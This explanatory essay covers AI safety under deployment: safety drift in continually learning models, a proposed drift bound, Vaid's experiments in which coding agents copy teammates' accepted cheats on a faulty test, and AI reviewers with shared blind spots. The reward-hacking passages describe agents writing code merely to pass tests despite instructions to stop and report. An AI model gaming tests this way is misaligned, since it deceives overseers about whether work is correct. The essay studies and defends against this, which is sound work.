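A system that learned continuously from its users might correct itself more quickly, but today's large language models don't normally do this. Developers train a model, fix its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), test it and release it. If the model later remembers a user's name, that is because the software stored the name and added it to the model's input, not because the weights changed. Even Cursor, which can retrain a model within hours, produces a separate version each time.

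Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes what could go wrong if the weights kept changing during use. A coding assistant refuses to help with hacking, and some users object that they are security professionals. Most of them are telling the truth, so the system learns that giving in after an objection usually satisfies people. It gradually refuses less, without anyone attacking it, and tests from before release no longer show how it behaves.

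Fixing such a system may also be harder. A developer can delete a harmful document from a system's stored files, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from a model's weights. The developer could restore an earlier version, but would lose everything useful the model had learned since. Ordinary learning could overwrite earlier safety training, because the same weights hold both.

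Oxford AIGI proposes a drift bound, a limit on how far a model may move from the version that passed its tests before it needs retesting. Suppose a system's refusal rate for dangerous requests falls by 0.05 percentage points a day, and the limit is 0.5 points. If staff compare each day's version with the previous day's, they never raise an alarm, even after 200 days, when the rate has fallen by ten points. If they compare it with the tested version, they find that it has reached the limit after ten days. They would also need separate limits for rare but dangerous behaviour.

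The most advanced models do not yet learn this way at scale. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a still-open forecast that an agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks after a month of working for customers, without switching to a newer model. So there is time to develop drift bounds before many people depend on such systems.

### Cheating that spreads without retraining

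A deployed system can change its behaviour even if its weights don't. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them running the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In many experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work.

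| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, with no team | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, and the instructions mattered as well. When one added sentence said that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated. The agents may have understood acceptance as permission, or they may have learned from the record a method that worked. Vaid's results suggest that both played a part.

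Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents where each saw the work of six neighbours. After Vaid planted one persistent cheater, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three further rounds, although none of the work was labelled as accepted. If a round took ten minutes, the rise would take half an hour, and a daily human review would come far too late.

Early warnings helped much more than late ones. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat that had not been labeled as accepted, 20% of agents still cheated, compared with 82% when the cheat already had that label. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings from honest agents and 30% without them. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, so that cheats are never labeled as accepted.

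This kind of fault may be easier to undo than one in a model's weights. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting again with a clean record might remove most of the effect, although Vaid didn't test whether deleting a rejected cheat stops the spread.

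The experiments don't show how often this happens in real work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The result also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Still, a developer who tested the main model by itself would have seen little cheating and might have released it for use in teams.

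### AI systems that oversee other AI systems

If agents can spread a fault within half an hour, people may need AI to check the agents. AI already speeds up some corrections. At Sangfor, for example, a largely automatic system builds a filter update within a day. An AI reviewer could also read every output of a large service as it appears, which no human team could do.

Christiano expects this to help, because in most fields checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He also expects AI to speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Vaid's reviewer is a small piece of evidence for the first claim. It ran the same model as the agents it checked but approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a model can evidently detect faults that it would also produce.

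But the reviewer had an easy job, since it only had to apply a clear rule to short pieces of code. Wentworth's medieval lord has a harder one, because he can't judge the advice he gets about gunpowder. If an AI reviewer and the AI it checks both misunderstand what people want, the reviewer will approve the mistake quickly and confidently. Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, partly because they do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

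A reviewer's value depends on which mistakes it misses. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 mistakes and the reviewer normally catches 95% of them, so 50 get through. If half of the mistakes come from a blind spot that the reviewer shares, it misses all 500 of those and 25 of the others, so 525 get through. The reviewer works just as fast in both cases, and its reports would look better in the second because it would flag only 475 problems instead of 950.

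People could detect the difference by checking a random sample of the outputs the reviewer approved. In a sample of 1,000, they should find about five mistakes if the two systems share the blind spot and usually none or one if they don't. This takes far less human time than reading every output. It works only if the human checkers can recognise the mistakes, so it would catch a wrong prescription more reliably than a subtle flaw in research that no person fully understands.

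An AI reviewer's decisions also have to affect what happens next. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing them. Automatically hiding rejected work might have prevented this. A developer could let AI reviewers take such reversible steps immediately and leave permanent changes, such as retraining or new rules, to people.

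That would keep some of the delay. Narayanan welcomes the need for human decisions because it gives people enough points at which to oversee the whole process. He thinks fully closed self-improvement could remove those points and proposes regulating it directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to improve decisions, but they expect human thinking and institutional schedules to remain a limit. Handing every correction to AI would remove that limit, but it would also remove the chance for a person to notice that the AI overseer was wrong.
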